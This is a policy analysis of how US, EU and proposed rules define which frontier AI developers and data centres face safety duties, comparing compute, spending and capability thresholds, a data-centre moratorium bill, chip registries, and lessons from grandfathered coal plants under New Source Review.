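A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 used 10^26 operations to define an "advanced artificial intelligence system". The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause work on systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists. That would be a far heavier burden, and it would apply at a tenth of the compute. Both bills are at an early stage, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the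 scope and timing of any federal law uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A lab with no product would therefore still be covered if it passed the compute and spending thresholds. Only revenue from AI counts, so a supermarket chain that trained one large model for its own use wouldn't meet the revenue threshold through its grocery sales.

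The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies the thresholds would reach as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. The thresholds would burden Anthropic as much as its largest rivals, and they would spare start-ups. This weakens the suspicion that Anthropic proposed the rules to burden its competitors, since such a strategy would be meant to hurt start-ups.

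Anthropic's proposed spending threshold of $1 billion a year comes to $3 billion over 36 months, three times the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. Company B, which spends $500 million a year, would be covered by the FRONTIER Act but not by Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill based on the proposal, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft is private, and its thresholds may differ from the proposal's.

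### The small lab and the efficient lab under each rule

| Rule | Small lab (above 10^26 operations, $50 million a year) | Efficient lab (3.6 × 10^24 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Lower tier | Outside |
| EU | Full duties for systemic risk | Basic duties; more if the Commission designates the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Lowest tier, or the middle one if it spent $1 billion in 36 months | Outside |
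| Anthropic's framework | Outside, unless it spends over $1 billion a year | Outside |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Inside | Outside |

The small lab has at least some duties under every rule except Anthropic's. The efficient lab has duties only in the EU, and only the basic ones unless the Commission acts. The gap left by compute thresholds is therefore harder to close, and it has clearer real examples. By Epoch AI's estimates, every DeepSeek model mentioned so far belongs in the right-hand column. V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, is 3% below the EU's upper threshold, and the estimate could easily be off by more than that.

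A real company in the small lab's position is harder to name, because it would need to have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, have revenue below $500 million including affiliates, and be willing to publish both figures. Safe Superintelligence may have been such a company in 2025 if it had trained a large enough model. Outsiders could not have found out through the state laws, because a developer that has released nothing and is below the revenue threshold does not have to file regular reports.

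### How developers get below a compute threshold

Some models stay below a threshold because another company has already done the expensive training. A developer that starts from an open-weight model pays only for what it adds, and the rules on modified models mostly don't count the original training toward that developer's total.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, reduces the computation needed even further. Suppose a company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens that a much larger model wrote. Training the smaller model takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 operations. If training the larger model took 2 × 10^26, the smaller one used about one eight-hundredth as much. The smaller model will usually be weaker overall, but it may nearly match the larger one on the tasks it was trained on, and a narrow skill such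 as finding software flaws can be dangerous without general ability.

The answer also depends on whether the law counts the compute used to produce the training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the model predicts without correcting itself. If the teacher has 500 billion active parameters, generating 2 trillion tokens takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 operations, eight times the student's own training. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include synthetic data generation in training compute. California's definition, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, lists the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but not generating the data. Here the total stays below 10^25 either way, but the difference could matter for a model near a threshold.

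New York's legislators saw this problem, and their 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. At the rental price used above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the student model in the example would have fallen below that threshold too.

Computation at run time never counts toward these thresholds, although the compute-equivalent gains reported by Davidson and colleagues suggest that it can replace a good deal of training. A developer with limited money can shift part of its costs from training to running the model, which customers pay for. It may do this for purely commercial reasons and fall outside the law's scope without intending to.

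The slowest cause affects every developer. Researchers find better designs, data and training methods, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. If it falls threefold each year, then after t years

compute needed = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

which gives 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. The efficient lab's model, at 3.6 × 10^24, would match a model from three years earlier that had only just crossed the American threshold. After two years at this rate, the EU's 10^25 would cover about what 10^26 covered at the start.

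Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level in language modelling had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of five to fourteen months. If a level of performance takes 10^26 operations to reach now, in two years it would take 3.6 × 10^24 at the fast end of that range and 3 × 10^25 at the slow end. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may not follow the same trend. A threefold annual fall is a reasonable working assumption, but legislators shouldn't write it into a formula.

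### How the same threshold covers more models

Large developers have so far combined more efficient methods with larger budgets instead of spending less, and falling chip prices let smaller companies follow them. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the $139 million run would cost about $48 million three years later, less than the small lab's yearly revenue.

In 2025 Epoch AI extended past trends in training compute to forecast how many models would exceed 10^26 operations. It expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means the total would almost double each year. A large developer may train several such models, so the number of companies training them would grow more slowly.

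The forecast is difficult to check because leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to infer it from hardware, cost and performance. Simple extrapolation can also mislead. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, apparently used less compute than the threshold, when the trend suggested that flagships would be well above it. One explanation is that developers were getting more from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and so had less need for larger pre-training runs. Slower growth in the number of models above the threshold therefore wouldn't mean that models were becoming less capable.

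A fixed compute threshold can therefore become too broad and too narrow at the same time. By 2030 it might cover 200 models, many of them ordinary for that year, while missing a more dangerous model that a specialist lab built with an efficient method. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the ordinary models but would also let more dangerous models escape, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single compute figure can correct both errors, which is a strong reason to combine it with another criterion.

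### What compliance costs a small firm

The largest figure in the American debate comes from the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, who estimated that a federal law overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Because it covers state AI laws of every kind, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025, it is almost no help in estimating what a safety framework would cost one lab.

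Suppose a large developer's duties require ten specialists at $300,000 each and a $2 million outside audit, for a total of $5 million a year. That would be 10% of the small lab's revenue, but 1% for a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold. It would also be less than 4% of the cost of the training run that brought the small lab under the law. The training run is a fairer comparison than revenue, because investors would pay for both the run and the compliance.

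The duties also differ widely in cost. The basic release report mostly repeats what a developer would put on its website anyway, and incident reports cost money only when an incident occurs. Most of the expense comes from audits and expert-run tests for biological risk. A small firm can reasonably object to a yearly audit, but its case against testing its most capable model once before release is weak.

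### The case for exempting small firms

The main reason to exempt small firms is competition. Compliance has fixed costs, so a uniform rule favours companies that can spread them over billions in sales. If the rule drives start-ups out, a few companies will control the technology, and society will depend on them to be careful. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Act's sponsors took account of this by basing duties on a developer's size. Small firms also tend to have fewer users and be less able to run thousands of agents at once, which limits some kinds of harm.

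The argument for exempting small developers is strong for a company with a modest model but weaker for a small lab whose model is as large as those of the leading companies. Stolen weights from that lab would be just as useful to a criminal, and a lab with few staff may be easier to steal from. Low revenue can also increase the danger, since a company short of money has more reason to launch early. The exemption should depend on the model as well as the company's revenue. The state laws do this only in part, because their lower tier includes no duty to assess risk.

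### Rules based on the company

An entity-based rule with a spending threshold avoids several problems with compute thresholds. A company can't escape the rule by distilling a model or moving computation to run time, because the money still appears in its accounts. The rule can cover all the company's models, including those it uses only internally and those it released years ago. Regulators also get a short, fairly stable list of companies to supervise, much as bank supervisors do.

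The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework include a spending test but apply it only to developers that also meet a compute threshold. A company that spent $3 billion a year on models below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill. Dropping the compute threshold would close that gap but would also cover companies that spend heavily on harmless AI, such as a carmaker developing self-driving software. Drafters could exclude them by counting only spending on general-purpose models.

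Spending tests miss efficient labs, which spend little, and they are also hard to apply. The bill counts money spent on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but a large technology company uses the same chips and engineers for research and for serving customers, and has some freedom in how it divides the costs between them. Foreign private companies may not publish accounts. A company-based rule therefore best suits the few large developers where most internal use takes place, and other developers need a second rule.

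### Rules based on what a model can do

A capability trigger bases a developer's duties on the dangerous things its model can do. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, its developer has duties, whatever the model cost and whoever built it. Such a rule would still cover dangerous models as training methods improved, and it would treat the small lab, the efficient lab and OpenAI alike. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted. Anthropic accepts in its framework that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls. It had already listed SB 53's reliance on training compute among the areas to build on when it endorsed the bill in 2025.

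Nobody knows whether a model meets a capability trigger until somebody has tested it. If every developer must test to find out whether it has duties, the rule covers every developer. If developers test only when they suspect a danger, the careless ones will never be covered. Results also depend on the prompts and tools the testers use, and a company just below the line has a reason not to try very hard. Unlike a capability trigger, a compute threshold lets an ordinary business know before it starts training whether the rule will cover it.

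Combining a compute threshold with tests would deal with much of this. Models trained above a low threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, could need only a short standard set of tests, and the results would decide whether fuller duties applied. This would cover the efficient lab but not a company training a small model for its own documents. Some of the tests are cheap, such as AISI's simulated network attack, though biology tests that need human experts cost far more. Government testers can also examine an open-weight model without its developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, so the trigger could work even for foreign labs that never file a report.

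### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Another proposal is to set the threshold relative to the largest models of the day, for example at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This keeps the number of covered models manageable without new legislation. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations and grew fourfold each year, the threshold would start at 5 × 10^25, then rise to 2 × 10^26 after one year and 8 × 10^26 after two. A relative threshold suits duties concerned with new capabilities, such as early testing by government experts, who have limited time and should spend it on models that can do things no earlier model could.

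For other duties it has the same flaw as the Seoul definition of frontier AI. A model trained with 10^26 operations would be covered in the first year but not in the second, even though its abilities hadn't changed. If efficiency triples each year, a new model could match it in the second year with only 3.3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold would therefore rise while the compute needed to create a given danger fell. It would also depend on a number that the leading company keeps secret, so a developer could gain or lose duties because of a rival's unannounced training run.

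The objection can be answered if defences improve as quickly as models do. Once hospitals and software companies have tools that prevent the harm a 2026 model could do, that model no longer needs close supervision. This is plausible for some cyberattacks, because a software update can permanently remove the flaw they exploit. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because a better model does not make people immune to a pathogen that an older model could help someone build. For those risks, the threshold should stay at the level of ability that makes the harm possible, and the compute figure used to estimate that ability should fall as methods improve.

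## Safety conditions tied to new data centres

A developer can keep a model's training compute secret more easily than it can hide a large data centre. The data centre's owner needs land, a grid connection and thousands of specialised chips, and a government can withhold some of these until the owner accepts safety conditions. The conditions can also cover unreleased models, because these run in data centres too. But if the conditions apply only to new sites, owners of existing ones can keep operating without accepting them.

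### Why regulate buildings and chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that regulators can watch frontier training because it depends on huge, visible infrastructure that only five to ten large companies can afford. Many steps in making the chips also involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. He and his co-authors estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are the most advanced AI chips, so regulating them would leave most computing unaffected.

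The weakness is that a building's size reveals little about what happens inside. A data centre might run weather forecasts one month and train a dangerous model the next, and the training doesn't require an enormous site. Suppose each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A 20-megawatt site could then run about 14,000 of them. At 40% of their peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take

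10^26 ÷ (14,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.8 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 207 days

The efficient lab could train its model there in about a week.

### The moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data centre construction. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. Congress has not passed the bill, which is separate from Sanders and Casar's bill to pause work on large models.

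The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading any AI data centre, "new or existing", from the day it became law. No work could "commence or proceed", so a company with a half-finished building would have to stop, even if it already had its permits. This is stricter than a bill with a typical grandfather clause, which would protect projects already under way.

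The bill covers any site that meets either of two tests. The first is that the owner uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. This test has no minimum power, so it could cover a 5-megawatt site. The second is that the site exceeds 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. This could cover a supercomputer that runs no AI. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a 60-megawatt campus into four small sites. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same tests and moratorium.

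The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either, and its sponsors have described the bill in narrower terms. Their summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), refers to "all new AI data center projects". The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers to the "expansion" of existing centres, which would not obviously include putting faster chips into the same building. The bill itself probably covers that, because it treats server racks as part of the data centre. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one looks like a repair, but if the manufacturer no longer sells that chip, it is unclear whether installing its successor would count as upgrading.

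Under the bill, the owner of an existing data centre could keep running it at full power and use it to train larger models than before, without meeting any safety condition. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including existing ones. These reports would have to cover matters such as water use, emissions, noise, wages and financing, but need not cover which models a company trains there or how much computing power it has. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits conditional on compliance. However, the bill sets no fines, and the permit condition matters little to an owner that has finished building.

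The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly lifted it. One condition is that the federal government must review and approve AI products "before those products are released", so the older closed model could stay on sale without a review. Other conditions concern data centres, including electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies and union jobs, but they apply only to sites built or upgraded after the moratorium ends. The bill would therefore exempt existing sites from both the pause and the rules that replaced it. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions, since one Congress cannot bind the next.

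The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, presumably to keep companies from building abroad instead. The ban would also cover re-exports and transfers within a country, so it would apply to some chips that are already overseas. A foreign data centre could still use the chips it has.

### Model evaluations as a condition of a lease

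On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The order defined these as centres able to develop, within a reasonable time, models that roughly match or surpass the best available at the time.

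The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) would require a company that owned or operated such a centre to sign an agreement with the Department of Commerce. Under the agreement, the company would help with research and evaluations to assess national-security and other significant risks from models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". The lease would also require security standards for model weights, and the company would have to work with the government on regular assessments of models developed there.

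The condition applied only to new sites, but it could cover models of any age. The agreement would cover the older closed model if a lessee moved it to the new data centre to serve customers, the older open-weight model if a company hosted it there, and an internal model that staff used there every day. The clause had no revenue or compute threshold for the models, so it could also cover the small lab and the efficient lab if they rented space at the site. None of the release-based rules covers all five cases.

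Still, the condition was much weaker than its scope suggests. It required companies to help the government evaluate a model, but not to fix the model or hold it back. The clause put this duty on the company that ran the data centre, and a cloud company that leased the land might not have had access to its customers' models. A developer could also avoid the condition entirely by building on private land, where, unlike on federal land, it wouldn't have to secure enough new clean power to run the data centre.

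President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. Its timetable called for construction to start by January 2026, so the evaluation condition probably never applied to a working data centre. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements".

Trump's replacement order, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offers faster permits and possible loans, grants and tax incentives without requiring model evaluations. A project can qualify by adding more than 100 megawatts of demand, which can include a large extension to an old data centre. The government could have asked for model evaluations in return for this support, even from owners expanding existing sites.

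### Reporting clusters that a company already had

An earlier Biden order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, did cover existing capacity. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster (a group of connected machines). The word "possess" extended the requirement to owners who had bought their chips before the order. Each report had to give the cluster's location and total computing power.

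The order in the Federal Register (2023) set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second for machines in a single data centre, linked by connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. About 100,000 H100s reach that threshold at peak speed. At 40% of peak, such a cluster could complete a 10^26-operation run in 29 days. But a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres would have had nothing to report, even though their combined computing power exceeded the threshold.

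The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). Once a company had reported, it would have to keep reporting as long as it met the criteria. If it stopped meeting them, it would still have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

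The proposed rule may have been narrower than the order. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarises the duty as applying to companies that acquire clusters, which might exclude a company that already had its cluster. Commerce's introduction to the rule, however, also includes companies that "have developed" a large cluster. AGORA's entry, based on a November 2024 copy, lists the rule as unfinished. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025.

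A report of this kind shows the government which companies can train very large models. Officials need that information before they can inspect or test anything, but the report alone doesn't make anything safer. The old data centre would have been reported if it was large enough.

### Registering and moving existing chips

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies keep a registry of advanced AI chips "from fabrication to data centre to destruction", with sellers reporting each transfer. He thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips, because anyone secretly supplying a frontier training run would have to divert a great many.

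A registry can include chips that companies bought years ago, although it would have to rely on old sales records for them. Some of Belfield's later steps work only for new chips, because they depend on features that manufacturers would build in. These features would confirm a chip's location, limit how many chips a user can connect, or shut a chip down unless it keeps receiving an authorised signal. Chips without them would remain harder to supervise, so the old data centre could be in the registry and still not be subject to the strictest controls.

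The most demanding proposal comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make countries move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor, regardless of when the chips were bought. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

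The two limits fit together. At 40% of their peak, 16 H100s would take

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

to reach the banned amount, so someone with an unmonitored cluster would struggle to break the ban. On the earlier assumption about power, the cluster would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly 1/900 of the moratorium bill's 20 megawatts. The efficient lab, whose model took 3.6 × 10^24 operations, could not train another like it.

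Including existing chips makes the treaty far more intrusive. Universities and ordinary businesses own clusters of this size, and governments would have to find these clusters, including those that changed hands without a public record. Owners would lose control of expensive equipment they bought legally. The moratorium bill avoids these problems by leaving existing sites alone, which also makes it much easier to enforce.

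### How quickly an exemption shrinks

Exempting existing data centres may seem harmless because the industry is growing so fast. Suppose total computing capacity is C when a rule takes effect and then grows by a factor g each year. If the exempt sites keep all their chips and add none, their share after t years is

exempt share = C ÷ (C × g^t) = 1 ÷ g^t

If an industry doubles every year (g = 2), the share falls to 12.5% after three years. If it grows 2% a year (g = 1.02), the share is still 67% after twenty years. A long exemption for old power plants therefore matters much more than it would in an industry that doubles every year.

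Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips together had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, and that the total was doubling about every seven months, or growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

| Yearly growth of total capacity | Exempt share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (g = 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% (g = 1.02) | 98% | 94% | 91% |
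| Doubling (g = 2) | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Epoch AI's rate (g = 3.3) | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |

If a rule had exempted every data centre that existed at the start of 2026, and growth continued at Epoch AI's rate, the exempt sites would have about 3% of world capacity by 2029. The rate may not last, because power stations and chip factories take years to build, but the share would fall quickly even at half that rate.

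### When the exempt share stays high

A moratorium stops the growth that would shrink existing sites' share of capacity. If nobody can add capacity, g is 1 and existing sites keep 100% of the total until the pause ends. Capacity abroad could still grow, more slowly if the export ban worked, but all US capacity would remain in buildings without a safety condition. Their owners would also have a reason to run old chips longer, since they couldn't add new ones. The large companies that own most of the sites would gain an advantage, and a small lab that rents computing power would probably pay more.

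Belfield's argument that advanced chips are "hard to stockpile" has the same problem, because it holds only while competitors keep getting better ones. He points out that each generation soon becomes outdated, so a company or country that loses access to new chips can't compete at the frontier. If everyone has to stop buying, though, a stockpile of today's chips keeps its value.

New chips in old buildings slow the decline even when the industry keeps growing. If the capacity of the exempt sites themselves changes by a factor h each year, the formula becomes

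exempt share = (h ÷ g)^t

When owners retire chips without replacing them, h is below 1. At g = 2, retiring 15% of exempt capacity a year lowers the three-year share from 12.5% to about 8%. If instead chips do 40% more work per watt each year and owners keep replacing the old ones, the same buildings would have 2.7 times their original capacity after three years on the same power supply. The exempt share would then be 34%. A rule that exempts a building therefore exempts much more than a rule that exempts the chips already inside it. The meaning of "upgrading" matters so much in the moratorium bill because, if owners could refit their sites during the pause, total capacity could nearly triple in three years without any new construction.

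Exempt sites' share of world capacity can also fall, say from 50% to 3%, without reducing the danger, because a company could still train a dangerous model in one of them. Exempt chips equal to 15 million H100s, running at 40% of their peak, can do about 1.9 × 10^29 operations a year, enough for about 1,900 training runs of 10^26 operations each. Most of these chips are serving customers, and many are in scattered sites that would be hard to use together, but 1% of them would be enough for 19 such runs a year.

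Better algorithms make this problem worse. If efficiency roughly triples each year, as assumed for the compute thresholds, a model that now takes 207 days to train at the 20-megawatt site would take 23 days on the same chips two years from now. Belfield acknowledges that major algorithmic improvements, or better ways to train one model across several sites, would weaken his case for controlling chips. They would also weaken a moratorium on new data centres, because a developer could link old ones instead of building a larger one.

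A moratorium could still reduce risk. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a shortage might slow the efficiency gains. A shortage would also limit how many copies of a model companies can run at once, which matters for incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, where about 700 agents worked together. Both benefits come from limiting total computing capacity. A moratorium would not make the models already running in existing data centres safer, and conditions on new sites would have nothing to apply to while construction was stopped.

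## What grandfathering did in power, chemicals and medical devices

An exemption for existing data centres matters less as owners retire them, but it may also lead owners to keep them running longer. Economists have studied this effect since the early 1980s, mostly in cars and power plants. The history of chemicals and medical devices shows that regulators can also end up knowing almost nothing about exempt products, and that new products can inherit an old exemption.

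### Why exempt equipment lasts longer

Suppose a company's coal boiler costs $40 million a year to run, and that cost rises by $2 million every year as the boiler wears out. A new boiler that makes the same electricity would cost $50 million a year, including construction. The company switches after five years, when the costs are equal. If the government requires scrubbers (equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust) on new boilers only, and a scrubber adds $12 million a year, the new boiler costs $62 million a year and the company waits eleven years to switch.

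Say the old boiler emits 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, a new one 6,000, and a new one with a scrubber 1,000. For the last column of the table, assume that a scrubber on the old boiler costs $16 million a year and cuts its emissions to 2,000 tons.

| | No rule | Rule for new boilers only | Rule for all boilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company replaces the old boiler after | 5 years | 11 years | 3 years |
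| Total emissions after 11 years | 86,000 tons | 110,000 tons | 14,000 tons |
| Total emissions after 20 years | 140,000 tons | 119,000 tons | 23,000 tons |

The rule for new boilers eventually reduces pollution, but until almost the sixteenth year, total pollution is higher than it would have been without the rule.

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, gives the general version. Vintage-differentiated regulation means stricter standards for units that enter service later, and grandfathering is the most common form. In his model, a company buys a machine if the machine's earnings over its life cover the purchase price:

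∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

Here NR is the machine's yearly net revenue before maintenance, C(t) is the cost of maintaining it at age t, r is the interest rate, T is the age at which the company scraps it, and M is the price of the machine. In a competitive market, companies keep adding machines until the two sides are equal, and they scrap each machine when C(T) = NR. A rule that applies only to new machines raises M. Companies then buy fewer machines, so the product becomes scarcer and its price and NR rise. An old machine's revenue now covers higher maintenance costs, so T rises.

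Retiring old machines later increases pollution only if new machines would have been cleaner anyway. Stavins considers this typical of environmental regulation, but whether total pollution rises depends on the numbers in each case.

Stavins reports the economist Howard Gruenspecht's estimates of how the 1981 US car standards affected sales and emissions. Gruenspecht estimated how new-car sales and scrapping respond to prices, then combined these estimates with the extra cost of a car that met the standards. He found that the standards cut new-car sales by 2–5% over the first five years, because some people kept their old cars. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower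 than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15% lower.

The perverse effect in cars was small and lasted only a few years. Gruenspecht calculated that paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars would have worked better than the standards. Stavins expects the effect to last much longer for things that wear out slowly, such as power plants and buildings.

Legislators often use grandfathering despite these drawbacks because building a control into a new plant is usually cheaper than adding it to an old one, and because owners object when the rules change after they have invested. Stavins also gives a political reason. Established companies can gain from strict standards for new plants, since the standards make it more expensive for rivals to enter or expand. Plants that haven't been built yet have no workers or shareholders to object to the cost.

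Legal scholars have been more critical of grandfathering. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that an exemption without significant limits creates bad incentives and can't be justified as fair. Huber (2011) calls the Clean Air Act's treatment of coal plants the most notorious example of overly generous relief.

### Coal plants under New Source Review

Congress added New Source Review to the Clean Air Act in 1977. A company that builds a large power plant must get a permit first and install approved pollution controls, which for a coal boiler effectively meant a scrubber. Units built before 7 August 1977 were exempt until their owners made a "major modification".

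Legislators expected the exemption to lose its effect over time because they thought a boiler would last about 30 years, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. An owner might keep an old boiler because permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014, according to the same paper. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a scrubber for a typical 700-megawatt unit cost $269 million to $329 million, as quoted in *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

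### What counted as a modification

A major modification is a physical or operational change that significantly increases a unit's net emissions. Regulators compare actual emissions before the change with projected emissions after it, which can penalise an improvement. Suppose a boiler emits 2 tons an hour and runs 5,000 hours a year, for a total of 10,000 tons. An upgrade makes it more efficient and cuts its emissions to 1.9 tons an hour. Its electricity is now cheaper, so the owner runs it for 6,000 hours a year, and its yearly emissions rise to 11,400 tons. The upgrade could bring the boiler under New Source Review even if dirtier plants nearby run less as a result.

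The *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act*, a bill in the 2025–26 Congress, would count only an increase in the maximum hourly rate. It would also exclude projects aimed at reliability, efficiency or safety, according to Baker Botts. The boiler in the example would stay exempt, but so would a worn-out boiler whose owner rebuilt it to run twice as many hours for another twenty years at the same hourly rate.

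Owners could also avoid review by describing the work as maintenance. The EPA exempts "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement", and owners used this exemption widely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Pollution*. Bialek and colleagues cite court documents in which a Duke Energy representative admitted that some of the company's exempt plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the generating unit. In 1999 the federal government began suing power companies for passing off major upgrades as routine work. Duke's case reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2007 that a lower court had been wrong to impose the hourly test on the EPA. Rabinowitsh analyses the decision in *Bringing New Source Review Back*.

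In 2003, the EPA tried to settle the maintenance question with a cost threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air and New Source Review* (2005) explains that the rule let owners replace a component with a functionally equivalent one if it cost less than 20% of the replacement value of the whole unit. On a unit worth $500 million, that would have allowed a $99 million replacement. The rule would have given owners certainty, but they could have used it to rebuild a plant one part at a time. A federal appeals court struck it down in an opinion by Judge Rogers (2006), because the act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions.

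A strict test may lead owners to put off useful work for fear of losing the exemption. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram found some evidence that the threat of enforcement reduced capital spending at old plants.

### How much longer the old plants ran

The best estimate of delayed retirement comes from Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025). *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* compares exempt boilers with regulated ones, using a new dataset of state sulphur rules to separate the effect of the federal exemption from that of state law. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a drop from 4% to about 1.6%. If those rates held for twenty years, 72% of the exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 44% without the exemption.

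Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or nearly seven weeks. Scrubbers cost money to operate, so a company with both kinds of boiler saves money by using the one without a scrubber. This part of the harm would occur even if no owner delayed retiring a boiler.

The 2025 paper estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide does up to $2.5 billion of damage a year. The 2022 version's estimate was up to $65 billion, so the dollar figure deserves little weight. The effect on retirement is more reliable, because it appears in both versions and rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 in the later one. In the 2022 version, the effect was smaller in states with strict sulphur rules of their own. This fits the theory, since an exemption from the federal rule is worth less to an owner who has to cut emissions anyway.

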